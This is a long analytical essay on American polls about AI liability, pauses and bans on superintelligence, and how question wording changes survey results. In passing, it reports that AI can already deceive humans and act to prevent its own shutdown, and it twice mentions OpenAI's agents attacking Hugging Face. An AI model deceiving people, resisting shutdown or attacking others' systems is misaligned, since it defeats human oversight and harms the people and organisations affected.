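The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* explains that American law already lets people sue a business for negligence if it failed to take the care it owed them. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide are relying on that principle in a lawsuit over ChatGPT's part in his death. So a respondent who agrees that AI companies should be liable may want a stricter law or only want the current one to apply.

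Four national polls asked about liability between 2023 and 2025.

| Sponsor and date | Whether companies should be liable for | Kind of harm | Carelessness | Liable | Not liable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI and YouGov, September 2023 | harms from technology they create | any | not mentioned | 73% | 11% | about 16% |
| AIPI, February 2024 | a virus that a user makes with help from their model | possibly catastrophic | not mentioned | 67% | 13% | about 20% |
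| The Argument, 2025 | chatbot advice, if following it leads to harm | any | not mentioned | 79% | not given | not given |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty" recommendations | any; weapons example on the other side | not mentioned | 59% | 20% | 21% |

*The wording in the AIPI rows follows its press releases, which summarize the questions. Their undecided shares are arithmetic. The Argument's 79% combines "definitely" and "probably".*

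None of the four asked whether the company had been careless. Taken literally, the first and third rows describe something close to strict liability, because harm alone is enough to make the company pay. But in The Argument's poll, 73% also wanted chatbots that give financial advice to meet the same legal standards as licensed financial advisers, and 75% wanted the equivalent for medical advice. Those standards differ from strict liability, because the law doesn't make an adviser pay every time an investment loses money. Many people in the 79% may therefore have been thinking of harm caused by bad advice.

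The prospect of catastrophe didn't raise support for liability. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of February 12, 2024 found six points less support for liability over the virus than the institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* had found for harms in general. Chance may account for some of the difference. But the virus question also involves a human wrongdoer, which gives respondents somebody else to blame. Some may also have imagined a computer virus, unless the full question was more specific than the press release.

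AI companies rely on that kind of distance in their own defense. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom The Argument quotes, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. Meta has argued that many companies help to build an AI product, so the company that trained the model shouldn't automatically be responsible for how the product behaves. The Argument replies that a consumer chatbot results from thousands of design decisions and that most people use it directly through the company that made it. It agrees that responsibility is less clear when a user has heavily modified a model. The questions in the table don't cover this dispute.

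The Argument supports liability in general but doubts that companies should be liable for all medical advice, because they would respond by making chatbots refuse to give any, and a chatbot that tells someone to go to the emergency room can save a life. The 75% who wanted medical standards for chatbots did not have to weigh the possible harm to users of losing that advice.

Support for liability is lowest in the one poll that made people choose between it and protecting companies. Demand Progress asked respondents whether they agreed more that people who suffer from faulty AI recommendations "should be able to hold AI developers and/or deployers liable for damages" or that Congress should protect companies if their services "cause unintended harm", for instance by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The weapons example makes protection sound reckless, and the liability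 statement mentions no comparable drawback. Even so, a fifth chose protection and another fifth were unsure. Among those who took a side, about 75% favored liability, compared with 87% in AIPI's 2023 poll.

The evidence on liability is thinner than the evidence on safety testing. All four polls predate 2026, and therefore the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. AIPI and Demand Progress both campaign for stronger rules, and none of the four polls tested its wording with a published split-ballot experiment. A majority probably supports some kind of liability, since every question found one, but support for any particular standard is unknown.

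Voters also don't seem to regard punishment after the harm as a replacement for checks before release. In AIPI's June 2024 poll, 24% chose self-regulation combined with prosecution of companies whose models people used for illegal activity, far fewer than chose certification by a government board. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 8% chose a "no regulation" option that placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. Both options combined liability with the absence of other rules, so voters may have been rejecting only the lack of rules.

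In Massachusetts, voters generally supported nine proposed AI rules in July 2026, including fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). Unlike damages, such fines can apply even if nobody is hurt, and the money doesn't go to victims.

In Illinois, the dispute was about a bill to limit liability, SB 3444, which covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, and it would have to publish reports on safety, security and transparency (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Miller's *It's just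 a bill* (Capitol Fax, 2026). Miller also reports that OpenAI had endorsed the bill but told the state Senate in May that it did not support the liability protection.

Wisor's summary of the question doesn't match the bill well, because "exempt from liability" sounds like complete immunity, while SB 3444 would still let victims sue a company that knowingly ignored a serious danger. The bill would protect companies that were careless without being reckless, such as one that failed to run a test most of its competitors run. To find out what Illinois voters think of that protection, a pollster would have to describe such a company and ask whether it should pay.

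## Do people want to pause or ban more powerful AI?

Licensing and liability rules would let AI companies keep building more powerful models under certain conditions. A pause would stop them temporarily, and a ban would stop them permanently. In polls since 2023, support for some kind of stop has ranged from "very few" Americans to 68%. Most of that range comes from the alternatives pollsters offered, and some comes from pollsters using "pause" and "ban" inconsistently. For example, AIPI uses "ban" for a stop that ends once research proves new systems safe, while other pollsters call nearly the same thing a "pause".

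### Polls before there was a bill

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), signed by technology leaders, asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov then found that more Americans supported than opposed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The Rethink Priorities survey that spring used more neutral wording and found slightly less support, but supporters still outnumbered opponents in every group it examined. The oldest respondents were the most supportive, and men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause.

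A six-month pause has a definite end, but later polls asked about slowing or preventing AI development without a time limit. In the summer of 2023, AIPI had YouGov ask 1,001 Americans about the speed of AI development. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up. That September, AIPI and YouGov asked 1,118 voters about AI far more capable than humans, and 63% thought that regulation should actively prevent it, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

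Support for slowing AI development is different from support for preventing superintelligence. People who want slower development may still want it to continue, while preventing superintelligence would not have taken away anything that respondents in 2023 were using or expected to use soon. Neither result shows how many people would have accepted a halt to the next version of ChatGPT.

### Bryson Gillette's two surveys

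The most detailed questions on superintelligence come from a survey that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran for FLI from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 adults reached by text message and through an online panel. The firm describes all of them as randomly selected but doesn't name the list it sampled from. Its margin of error of ±2.2 points doesn't account for weighting.

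Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description gave examples, named companies that intend to build such systems, and mentioned the enormous benefits that proponents expect and the extreme risks that critics fear. Respondents then rated possible benefits and risks one at a time. For example, 67% thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to.

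When Bryson Gillette asked how development should proceed, caution won easily:

- 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI;
- about 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe;
- 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible;
- 16% gave answers in between.

The firm combines the 30% and the 34% into a group of 64% who are "not bought in". Both parts of that group oppose building superhuman AI for now, since nobody has confirmed that it would be safe. If somebody did, the 34% would want to go ahead, while the 30% would still want a ban.

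The same survey asked about several approaches to regulation, and just under two-thirds of respondents supported "an immediate pause on development until safety is proven". Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents rated each approach separately, so more than a third of them must have supported both, even though development can't be slow and paused at the same time. Many of them probably wanted to express caution and supported each cautious option they were shown.

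Some people who supported a pause may have been agreeing with whatever they were asked about. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and sorted them by score. Among the lowest scorers, a pause was the second most popular approach, behind heavy regulation, yet 39% of this group also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares in any group. A pause also ranked in the top three among people who had never used AI tools, people without a college degree and households earning less than $50,000, but not among high scorers.

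High scorers were the most cautious group on superhuman AI itself, with 72% "not bought in", compared with 49% of low scorers. FLI's supporters could reasonably cite this as evidence that knowledge makes people more careful, but the quiz partly measured whether people had heard bad news about AI. Its questions covered whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer to both was yes. Someone who knows those two facts has more reason to worry, whatever else they know about AI. People who worked in AI were much keener on development, with 52% supporting an unrestricted approach.

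A second Bryson Gillette survey polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined in the survey as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. If it were built, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control.

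The drop from 64% to 58% doesn't mean that opposition fell. The 2025 figure is for all adults and includes people who would allow superhuman AI once it was safe. The 2026 figure is for registered voters and covers opposition to *companies* building it. Some of the 58% may want a law against superintelligence, while others may dislike the companies or think a government laboratory should do the work.

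### The Sanders–Casar proposal

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban it permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

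Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the proposal and released the results the following week. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, leaving about 7% undecided. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

This is the highest support for a pause or a ban in any 2026 poll that asked people to support or oppose one. But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and respondents could only accept or reject the pair. If people said yes only when they liked both, at least 68% support each. If they said yes when they liked at least one, at most 68% support each, and support for one could be far lower. Some respondents probably answered each way, so the 68% doesn't measure support for either the pause or the ban alone.

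The pause probably contributed more to the 68% than the permanent ban did. In the first Bryson Gillette survey, an "immediate pause" had about twice as much support as the view that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. However, those were different questions in a different year, and respondents could choose a milder answer than "never".

The bill also goes further than the short description voters heard, at least as Common Dreams summarizes it. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new agency would have cabinet rank, monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

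The bill's definition of superintelligence matters even more than its penalties. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would take "superintelligence" to mean something well beyond human ability, which is how Bryson Gillette defined superhuman AI in its poll. A system that merely matches people is closer to what the firm called "expert-level AI". Respondents were a little less cautious about that, with 56% "not bought in" compared with 64% for superhuman AI. A lawyer could even argue that some models already on sale meet the bill's definition. Voters who thought they were banning a future technology might feel differently about a law that also removed current models.

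### How the same ban got 63% and 21%

In its June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to make three choices, each between two of the following approaches:

- **No regulation.** AI systems and their producers would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Regulatory guardrails.** Companies would have to put safety measures and security standards in place for their most advanced models. These would include guardrails against extreme risks, such as AI helping someone create bioweapons or evading human control.
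- **Ban.** For the time being, it would be illegal to build AI systems more powerful than those that already exist. Companies could build them only after more research had proved that they would be safe.

AIPI used the same description of each approach every time, apart from a trivial change of wording in the ban. Only the opponent changed.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
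|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 74% to 8% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% | 66% to 19% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |

*Source: AI Policy Institute, June 2026. The remaining respondents in each row were not sure.*

63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% chose it when the alternative was guardrails. This 42-point gap is about ten times the poll's margin of error. In all three questions, the option printed second won. If every respondent saw that order, its position might have helped it a little, but not nearly enough to explain these margins.

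The three results are consistent if most voters rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. A ban can then easily beat no regulation and still lose heavily to guardrails, without any voter changing their mind. Only 8% preferred no regulation to guardrails, so the 63% reflects dislike of having no rules at least as much as enthusiasm for a ban.

Assuming that the same people answered all three questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails (63 − 21 = 42), so for them the ban was a fallback. At most 21% can have ranked it first, because anyone who did would have chosen it both times. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 19% weren't sure, compared with 13% or 14% on the other two questions, perhaps because the option they wanted was missing.

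The parties also look further apart without a middle option. When the alternative to a ban was no regulation, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose the ban, a larger gap than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. When the alternative was guardrails, the gap was eight points, which could be due to chance.

The AI Policy Institute says the 63% reads "like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This interpretation suits the institute, which lobbies for mandatory standards rather than a ban, but the data support it. A group that wanted a ban could have asked only the third question and truthfully reported that voters prefer a ban by almost four to one. Support for a local ban on data centers likewise fell 19 points once the alternative included guardrails.

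The guardrails option is flawed too, so the 21% probably underestimates demand for a halt. AIPI described guardrails by what they are supposed to achieve, including stopping AI from evading human control. Respondents who believed this could choose the main benefit of a ban without giving up new models. The description did not mention that developers might be unable to build guardrails that reliable, and voters who doubted the guardrails would work would have had more reason to choose the ban.

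One of AIPI's agree/disagree statements shows how much that doubt could matter. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them, and 8% disagreed. This is close to AIPI's ban, since both would stop companies from building something until they had shown it was safe. Yet 66% chose guardrails over the ban, so at least 48% of voters agreed with the statement but turned down the ban (82 + 66 − 100 = 48).

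These voters may have had good reasons. "Smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than those currently in existence", and "should not" sounds milder than "illegal". The guardrails option also mentioned human control, which may have seemed sufficient. But the agree/disagree statement offered no alternative, which made agreeing easier.

### Slowing down as a third option

Support for a halt falls even further when slowing down is the middle option than when guardrails are. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, 2026 (margin of error ±2.5 points). Most wanted companies to slow AI development, and very few wanted them to stop it completely.

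A complete stop had little support even after events that gave people plenty of reasons to choose it. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On September 8, the day before Data for Progress released its poll, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in an essay on September 12. Because he heads a leading AI company, his essay may have made slowing down seem like the responsible position.

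But stopping AI completely is much more drastic than pausing work on more powerful models. It has no end date or condition for resuming, and some respondents may have thought it meant switching off the AI tools they already use. A person who wants a one-year pause would probably choose "slow down" over "stop completely". In Quinnipiac's poll a week later, 30% chose a softer option, stopping until safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down.

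Support for a pause is higher when pollsters don't offer slowing down as an option. From September 13 to 15, the London research firm Public First ran a poll for Politico that offered two positions, described in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. One was that AI is good enough now, so developers should pause further development to reduce the risks. The other was that development should continue because it could bring significant benefits. Among Americans, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, so about a fifth didn't know.

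Neither AIPI's third question nor Politico's had a middle option, but AIPI found 63% support for a ban and Politico only 48% for a pause. The most likely reason is that the alternatives were so different. AIPI's alternative was an absence of rules, with no stated benefits, while Politico's was continued progress with stated benefits. Politico also paired the pause with the claim that AI is already good enough, which would have been hard to accept for people who think today's AI is poor but dangerous.

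Answers differed by 2024 vote, as they did in AIPI's question. Donald Trump's voters were nearly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Kamala Harris's voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%, according to The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

Some news coverage of Politico's poll has reported a plurality as a majority. Digi24, a Romanian broadcaster, opens its report by saying that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want to suspend AI development. The figures later in the report, for the six countries polled, range from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Only the British figure is over half, and with a margin of error of about two points, the true share there could also be below half.

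### What the questions leave out

Pollsters have specified very little about how long a pause on AI development would last, who would have to obey it, what would happen in other countries or what would end it. A law would have to specify all of these.

| Poll | What would stop | What would end the stop | Main alternative | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, fall 2025 | development of advanced AI | proof of safety | opposing the pause | just under two-thirds |
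| Bryson Gillette for FLI, fall 2025 | superhuman AI | nothing (30%), or confirmation of safety and control (about 34%) | developing it normally or fast | 64% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | systems more powerful than today's | research that proves safety | no regulation | 63% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | systems more powerful than today's | research that proves safety | guardrails | 21% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | advanced AI for a time, superintelligence for good | for the pause, new federal rules | opposing the bill | 68% |
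| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | further development | not stated | continuing, for the benefits | 48% |
| CBS News, September 2026 | all AI development | not stated | slowing down | "very few" |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | work on powerful systems | someone able to evaluate safety | slowing down | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | companies building superintelligence | not stated | not opposing it | 58% |

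*Wordings are shortened. For Data for Progress, Politico, CBS and the 2026 Bryson Gillette survey they follow news reports. The condition in the Data for Progress row comes from the bill.*

None of these pollsters said how long a pause or ban would last. Most of the conditions sound temporary, but they could last indefinitely. AIPI's ban applies "for the time being", yet it ends only when research has proved that more powerful systems are safe, and researchers don't currently know how to prove that for a general-purpose model. The supporters might therefore include both people who imagined a few months of extra tests and people who imagined a halt lasting decades.

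The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would instead end when the new agency is running and has written its rules, whether or not anyone has proved anything safe. An efficient agency could end it within a year, which would be too soon for people who want to wait for proof. If Congress set up the agency but underfunded it, the pause could last much longer than many supporters expected. A poll could easily describe each ending separately, but the published figures combine everyone who supports a "pause".

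The questions are also unclear about who must stop and what counts as more powerful. Taken literally, AIPI's ban covers everyone who builds AI, including universities and the military, and possibly a specialized program that predicts the weather better than current ones. The 2026 Bryson Gillette question covers only companies. The meaning of "more powerful than those currently in existence" also depends on when the ban takes effect. Axios reports that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day Sanders announced his bill. A ban that took effect in June, when AIPI asked its question, would presumably have stopped Astra. The same ban enacted in October would have allowed Astra and prohibited anything more powerful.

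None of these questions mentions other countries, at least in the published wordings and summaries. A law passed by Congress would bind companies in the United States and leave those in China or France free to continue. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to address this by making it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. Trump voters reacted very differently to a separate question about competition in Politico's poll, with nearly half not wanting the country to fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. The first Bryson Gillette survey comes closest to covering the issue, because respondents had already rated "competing with other countries" as a possible benefit of superhuman AI, but they were not asked whether they would want the United States to pause alone.

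### First choice or fallback

The evidence against a public demand for a pause comes from polls that offer a milder option. About 21% preferred a ban to guardrails, and 30% preferred a conditional stop to a slowdown. The share who told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI was also 30%. These polls asked about different things, but in each, roughly a fifth to a third of the public put a halt first. Majorities support a halt only when pollsters remove the milder options or let people support several approaches at once. None of the questions made respondents give up anything they valued, such as a better medical tool. But Politico's question mentioned benefits in general, and it got the lowest support of the two-way questions without a guardrails option.

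On this view, people who say AI is developing "too fast" want it to slow down. They made up 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Reading that majority as support for a halt would repeat the mistake people made with the 72% figure from 2023.

The case for taking the numbers at face value starts with current law. Mousicos notes that the United States still has no federal AI law and that President Trump has largely backed away from regulation. A voter who wants guardrails but can't get them has to compare a pause with the current situation. If that situation resembles AIPI's "no regulation", then the 63% to 17% result describes the choice voters face, and the 66% to 21% result describes one Congress hasn't given them. People often settle for a second choice in politics, and their support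 for it is still real.

The condition attached to most of these proposals also strengthens this case. People who want companies to wait until they can prove they can control their systems are asking for a pause until then. That includes the 82% who agreed with AIPI's statement, even if many of them did not think of it as a pause. Bernie Sanders's Senate office points out that Meta and OpenAI said last year that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely without new safeguards, and that Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. A voter who favors such a pause is therefore asking the government to enforce something close to what these companies offered.

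The argument from current law has weaknesses, though. Current policy is looser than AIPI's guardrails but stricter than its "no regulation" option, under which only users would be responsible for illegal activity. Some states have passed their own AI laws, and companies can already face lawsuits over harm. More importantly, opponents of a pause can propose mandatory testing instead of defending current policy, and several members of Congress have already proposed it. In AIPI's poll, the ban lost two-thirds of its supporters when respondents were offered that kind of alternative.

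## How much can the wording of a question change the answer?

When AIPI asked voters about a ban on more powerful AI, 63% or 21% supported it, depending on the alternative offered. Researchers have measured effects like this since the 1940s, mainly with split-ballot experiments, which randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Comparing two separate polls is weaker evidence, because they also differ in who answered, when they answered and what they were asked just before. Most of the differences in AI polling that people attribute to wording come from comparing separate polls.

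### Agreeing with statements

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) is the standard work on question wording, ran the best-known test of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They asked some people whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They gave others the reverse statement, and about 57% agreed. At least 17% of the public would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they were given (60 + 57 − 100 = 17). In a 2010 review of eight studies, Jon Krosnick and Presser found that, on average, the share of people who agreed with a statement was 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose the same view in a forced choice.

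In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 82% to 86% of respondents agreed with the three agree/disagree statements, while support on the eight questions about federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. The averages are 84% and 67%, and the usual level of acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, would explain most of that 17-point gap. But the policies in the statements are also less demanding, since an off switch sounds less burdensome than a review process.

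Acquiescence raises agreement with a statement, but people still reject some statements. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

Researchers can also include statements that point in opposite directions, which limits the effect of respondents agreeing with everything. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two favored slowing AI down and one opposed regulation that would slow it, so the researchers reversed the score on the last one before averaging. Someone who strongly agrees with all three gets 7, 7 and 1, an average of 5, which is still above the midpoint of 4 because only one statement was reversed. The study's measure of support for bans used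 three statements that all favored a ban, so the same person would score 7 on it.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Donald Rugg (1941) found that 62% of respondents said the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should "forbid" them. Excluding people with no opinion, the figures were 75% and 54%, a gap of about 21 points. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found gaps of roughly the same size, though Americans had become much more tolerant of such speeches by then. The usual explanation is that both verbs describe an active step, and people without strong feelings say no to either.

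AIPI's data-center questions use the gentler wording. The option reads "Do not allow data centers", and new ones "would not be allowed" in the respondent's community. AIPI's report calls this option a ban throughout, which is closer to "forbid". If the old effect carries over, fewer people would have picked an option with the word "ban". AIPI's question about banning more powerful AI did use the harsh wording ("Ban", "illegal"), so the same effect would have made the 63% lower than it would have been with gentler wording.

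### Opinions people form on the spot

In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion.

Rethink Priorities called the results of its 2023 survey on an AI pause preliminary, because the topic is complicated and new to most respondents. It said more work was needed to make sure its questions didn't collect "pseudo-opinions".

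About 80% of voters in AIPI's poll took a side on giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis, though probably no more than a few of them had heard of the office. Unlike the Public Affairs Act, the office is real, and AIPI described it in a long paragraph with an argument from each side. The answers are therefore reactions to that paragraph. They may be sensible, and a campaign could produce them again, but they don't show what voters wanted before they saw the question.

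In Schuman and Presser's experiments, explicitly offering a "don't know" option raised the share of people giving no opinion by around 20 points. It usually left the balance of opinion among everyone else about the same, so analysts often compare polls after dropping the undecided.

The wording of the middle option also matters. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 37% of people were "equally concerned and excited" about AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. AIPI offered "totally neutral" instead, and 19% chose it, with 56% concerned and 18% excited. People with strong mixed feelings fit Pew's middle option but aren't neutral, so they have to lean one way in AIPI's poll. The two polls found fairly similar levels of concern, but AIPI's excited share is twice Pew's. Some of that difference may be because AIPI polled likely voters from opt-in panels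 and asked about the growth of AI rather than its use in daily life.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Nearly every pollster asks about the pace of AI, so this question gives the best view of what answer options do.

| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
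| Economist/YouGov, May 9–11 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | no such answer shown | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | adults | 63% | 24% | 2% | about 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September | adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | 65% |

*The last column is arithmetic, as are the unsure shares for July and September. Pew and YouGov's later polls used "too quickly" rather than "too fast".*

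The eight-point gap between Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov's first May poll is probably due to one of them not offering "not sure" as an answer. Among people who took a side, Pew's figure is actually higher.

YouGov's two spring polls make a better comparison, because the same company polled the same population less than three weeks apart. In The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of early May, 71% said AI was moving too fast. In the later Economist/YouGov poll, which added a "don't know" option, 65% did and 12% chose "don't know". The fall was largest among independents, from 69% to 59%, which makes sense if they follow the subject less closely. Six points is slightly more than chance would normally produce, but this wasn't a split-ballot experiment, and the wording and the preceding question also changed. The early May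 poll asked how people felt about the pace of AI, right after a question on affirmative action. The later one asked whether AI was advancing "too quickly or too slowly", just after a question on whether AI thinks better or worse than humans.

"Don't know" answers can't explain AP-NORC's 64%, because almost everyone took a side, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the same poll, 8% said AI was moving too slowly, at least four times the share in any of the other polls. Wording might account for that, but so might politics. The share of Republicans who told YouGov that AI was moving too fast fell from 68% in early May to 66% around June 1 and 56% in July, and about half told AP-NORC the same in September. President Trump was arguing against a slowdown over those months. Democrats stayed between 68% and 77% throughout. The trend is only suggestive, because the party samples are small and come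 from two pollsters. But wording can't have caused the fall between the June and July polls if YouGov kept its question, as its write-ups suggest.

Opinion can change substantially even when the wording of a question stays the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about new data centers in people's own areas in February and March 2026, and again in June and July. Opposition rose from 49% to 61%, and 1,241 people answered both times, so a change of sample can't explain the rise. A similar gap between two pollsters' results could therefore reflect a change in opinion between the polls rather than a difference in wording.

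The lowest "too fast" figure comes from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reports that half of them thought AI was moving too fast. That is 14 points below AP-NORC's figure for the same month, a gap far too large to be chance. The sponsor doesn't explain the gap, because the poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry spent heavily to defeat, and he would have no reason to want a low number. Polling registered voters rather than all adults might matter, since voters are older. But it's hard to know even the direction of that effect, because YouGov found older people more likely to say "too fast" and AP-NORC found the young more concerned. My best guess is that the answer options explain the gap, but only the topline can settle that.

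Some questions about the pace of AI development measure people's expectations rather than their approval. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Someone who had always expected a reckless race, and opposes it, would be in the 38%.

### One-sided descriptions, and the experiments on AI

Stanley Payne's *The Art of Asking Questions* (1951) gives a famous example of how omitting a counterargument can change the answer. In one group, 63% thought manufacturers that lay off workers in slack periods could arrange things to avoid it. Another group's question added "or do you think layoffs are unavoidable?", and only 35% thought companies could avoid them. The added words raised a possibility that many people hadn't considered.

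The nearest thing in AI polling is a 2023 experiment on the six-month pause. In early April YouGov (2023) had told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It gave no argument against. Support came to 69% (41% strongly), opposition to 13%, and 18% weren't sure. After criticism of that wording, YouGov ran the question again and split its respondents into three groups:

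- with no background at all, 58% supported a pause;
- with the technology leaders' case for it, 61% did;
- with a case for and a case against, 60% did.

YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference. The gaps were small, and it would have needed about 2,000 people in each group to distinguish a three-point difference from chance, but it would easily have detected an effect about as large as Payne's.

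The results differed more between YouGov's two polls than between any two wordings. The version with the technology leaders' argument got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, though YouGov ran both in the same month. Something about the samples, the dates or the surrounding questions must be responsible. Comparing only the 69% with the 58% would suggest that the argument added 11 points, when in the experiment it added three.

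Rethink Priorities asked about the pause soon afterwards, in wording meant to put less pressure on people to say yes. It estimated 51% support and 25% opposition, but it also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. The wording, the neutral option or other differences between the polls could explain the lower support, and comparing separate polls can't isolate the effect of each.

GovAI, a research group on AI governance, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and asked whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" need careful management. Which term people saw made no difference to their answers. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied the information that 2,142 Americans got before the policy questions. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies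 to companies that adopt it. This is similar to opening a poll question with a list of benefits, though the messages were only about the environment.

A conjoint experiment goes further by varying the proposal itself. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed people pairs of invented regulations that differed in their purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and whether they would be national or international. People chose one from each pair and then rated both. With enough pairs, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. Few AI policy polls can do that, and AIPI's eight questions on oversight show why it would be useful.

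### Eight questions about oversight

AI Policy Institute presents these eight questions as evidence that support for federal oversight survives changes in "framing". This is how they ran in the topline's order:

| Question number | Oversight option | Set against | Oversight | Other side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Tests by government experts | opposing them | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| 12 | Formal review before release | opposing it | 65% | 19% | 15% |
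| 13 | Required review | voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| 14 | Focus on safety review | focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| 15 | Review like that for new drugs | light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| 16 | Government-led standards | company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| 26 | Guardrails | no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| 31 | Company safety tests | opposing the bill | 71% | 13% | 16% |

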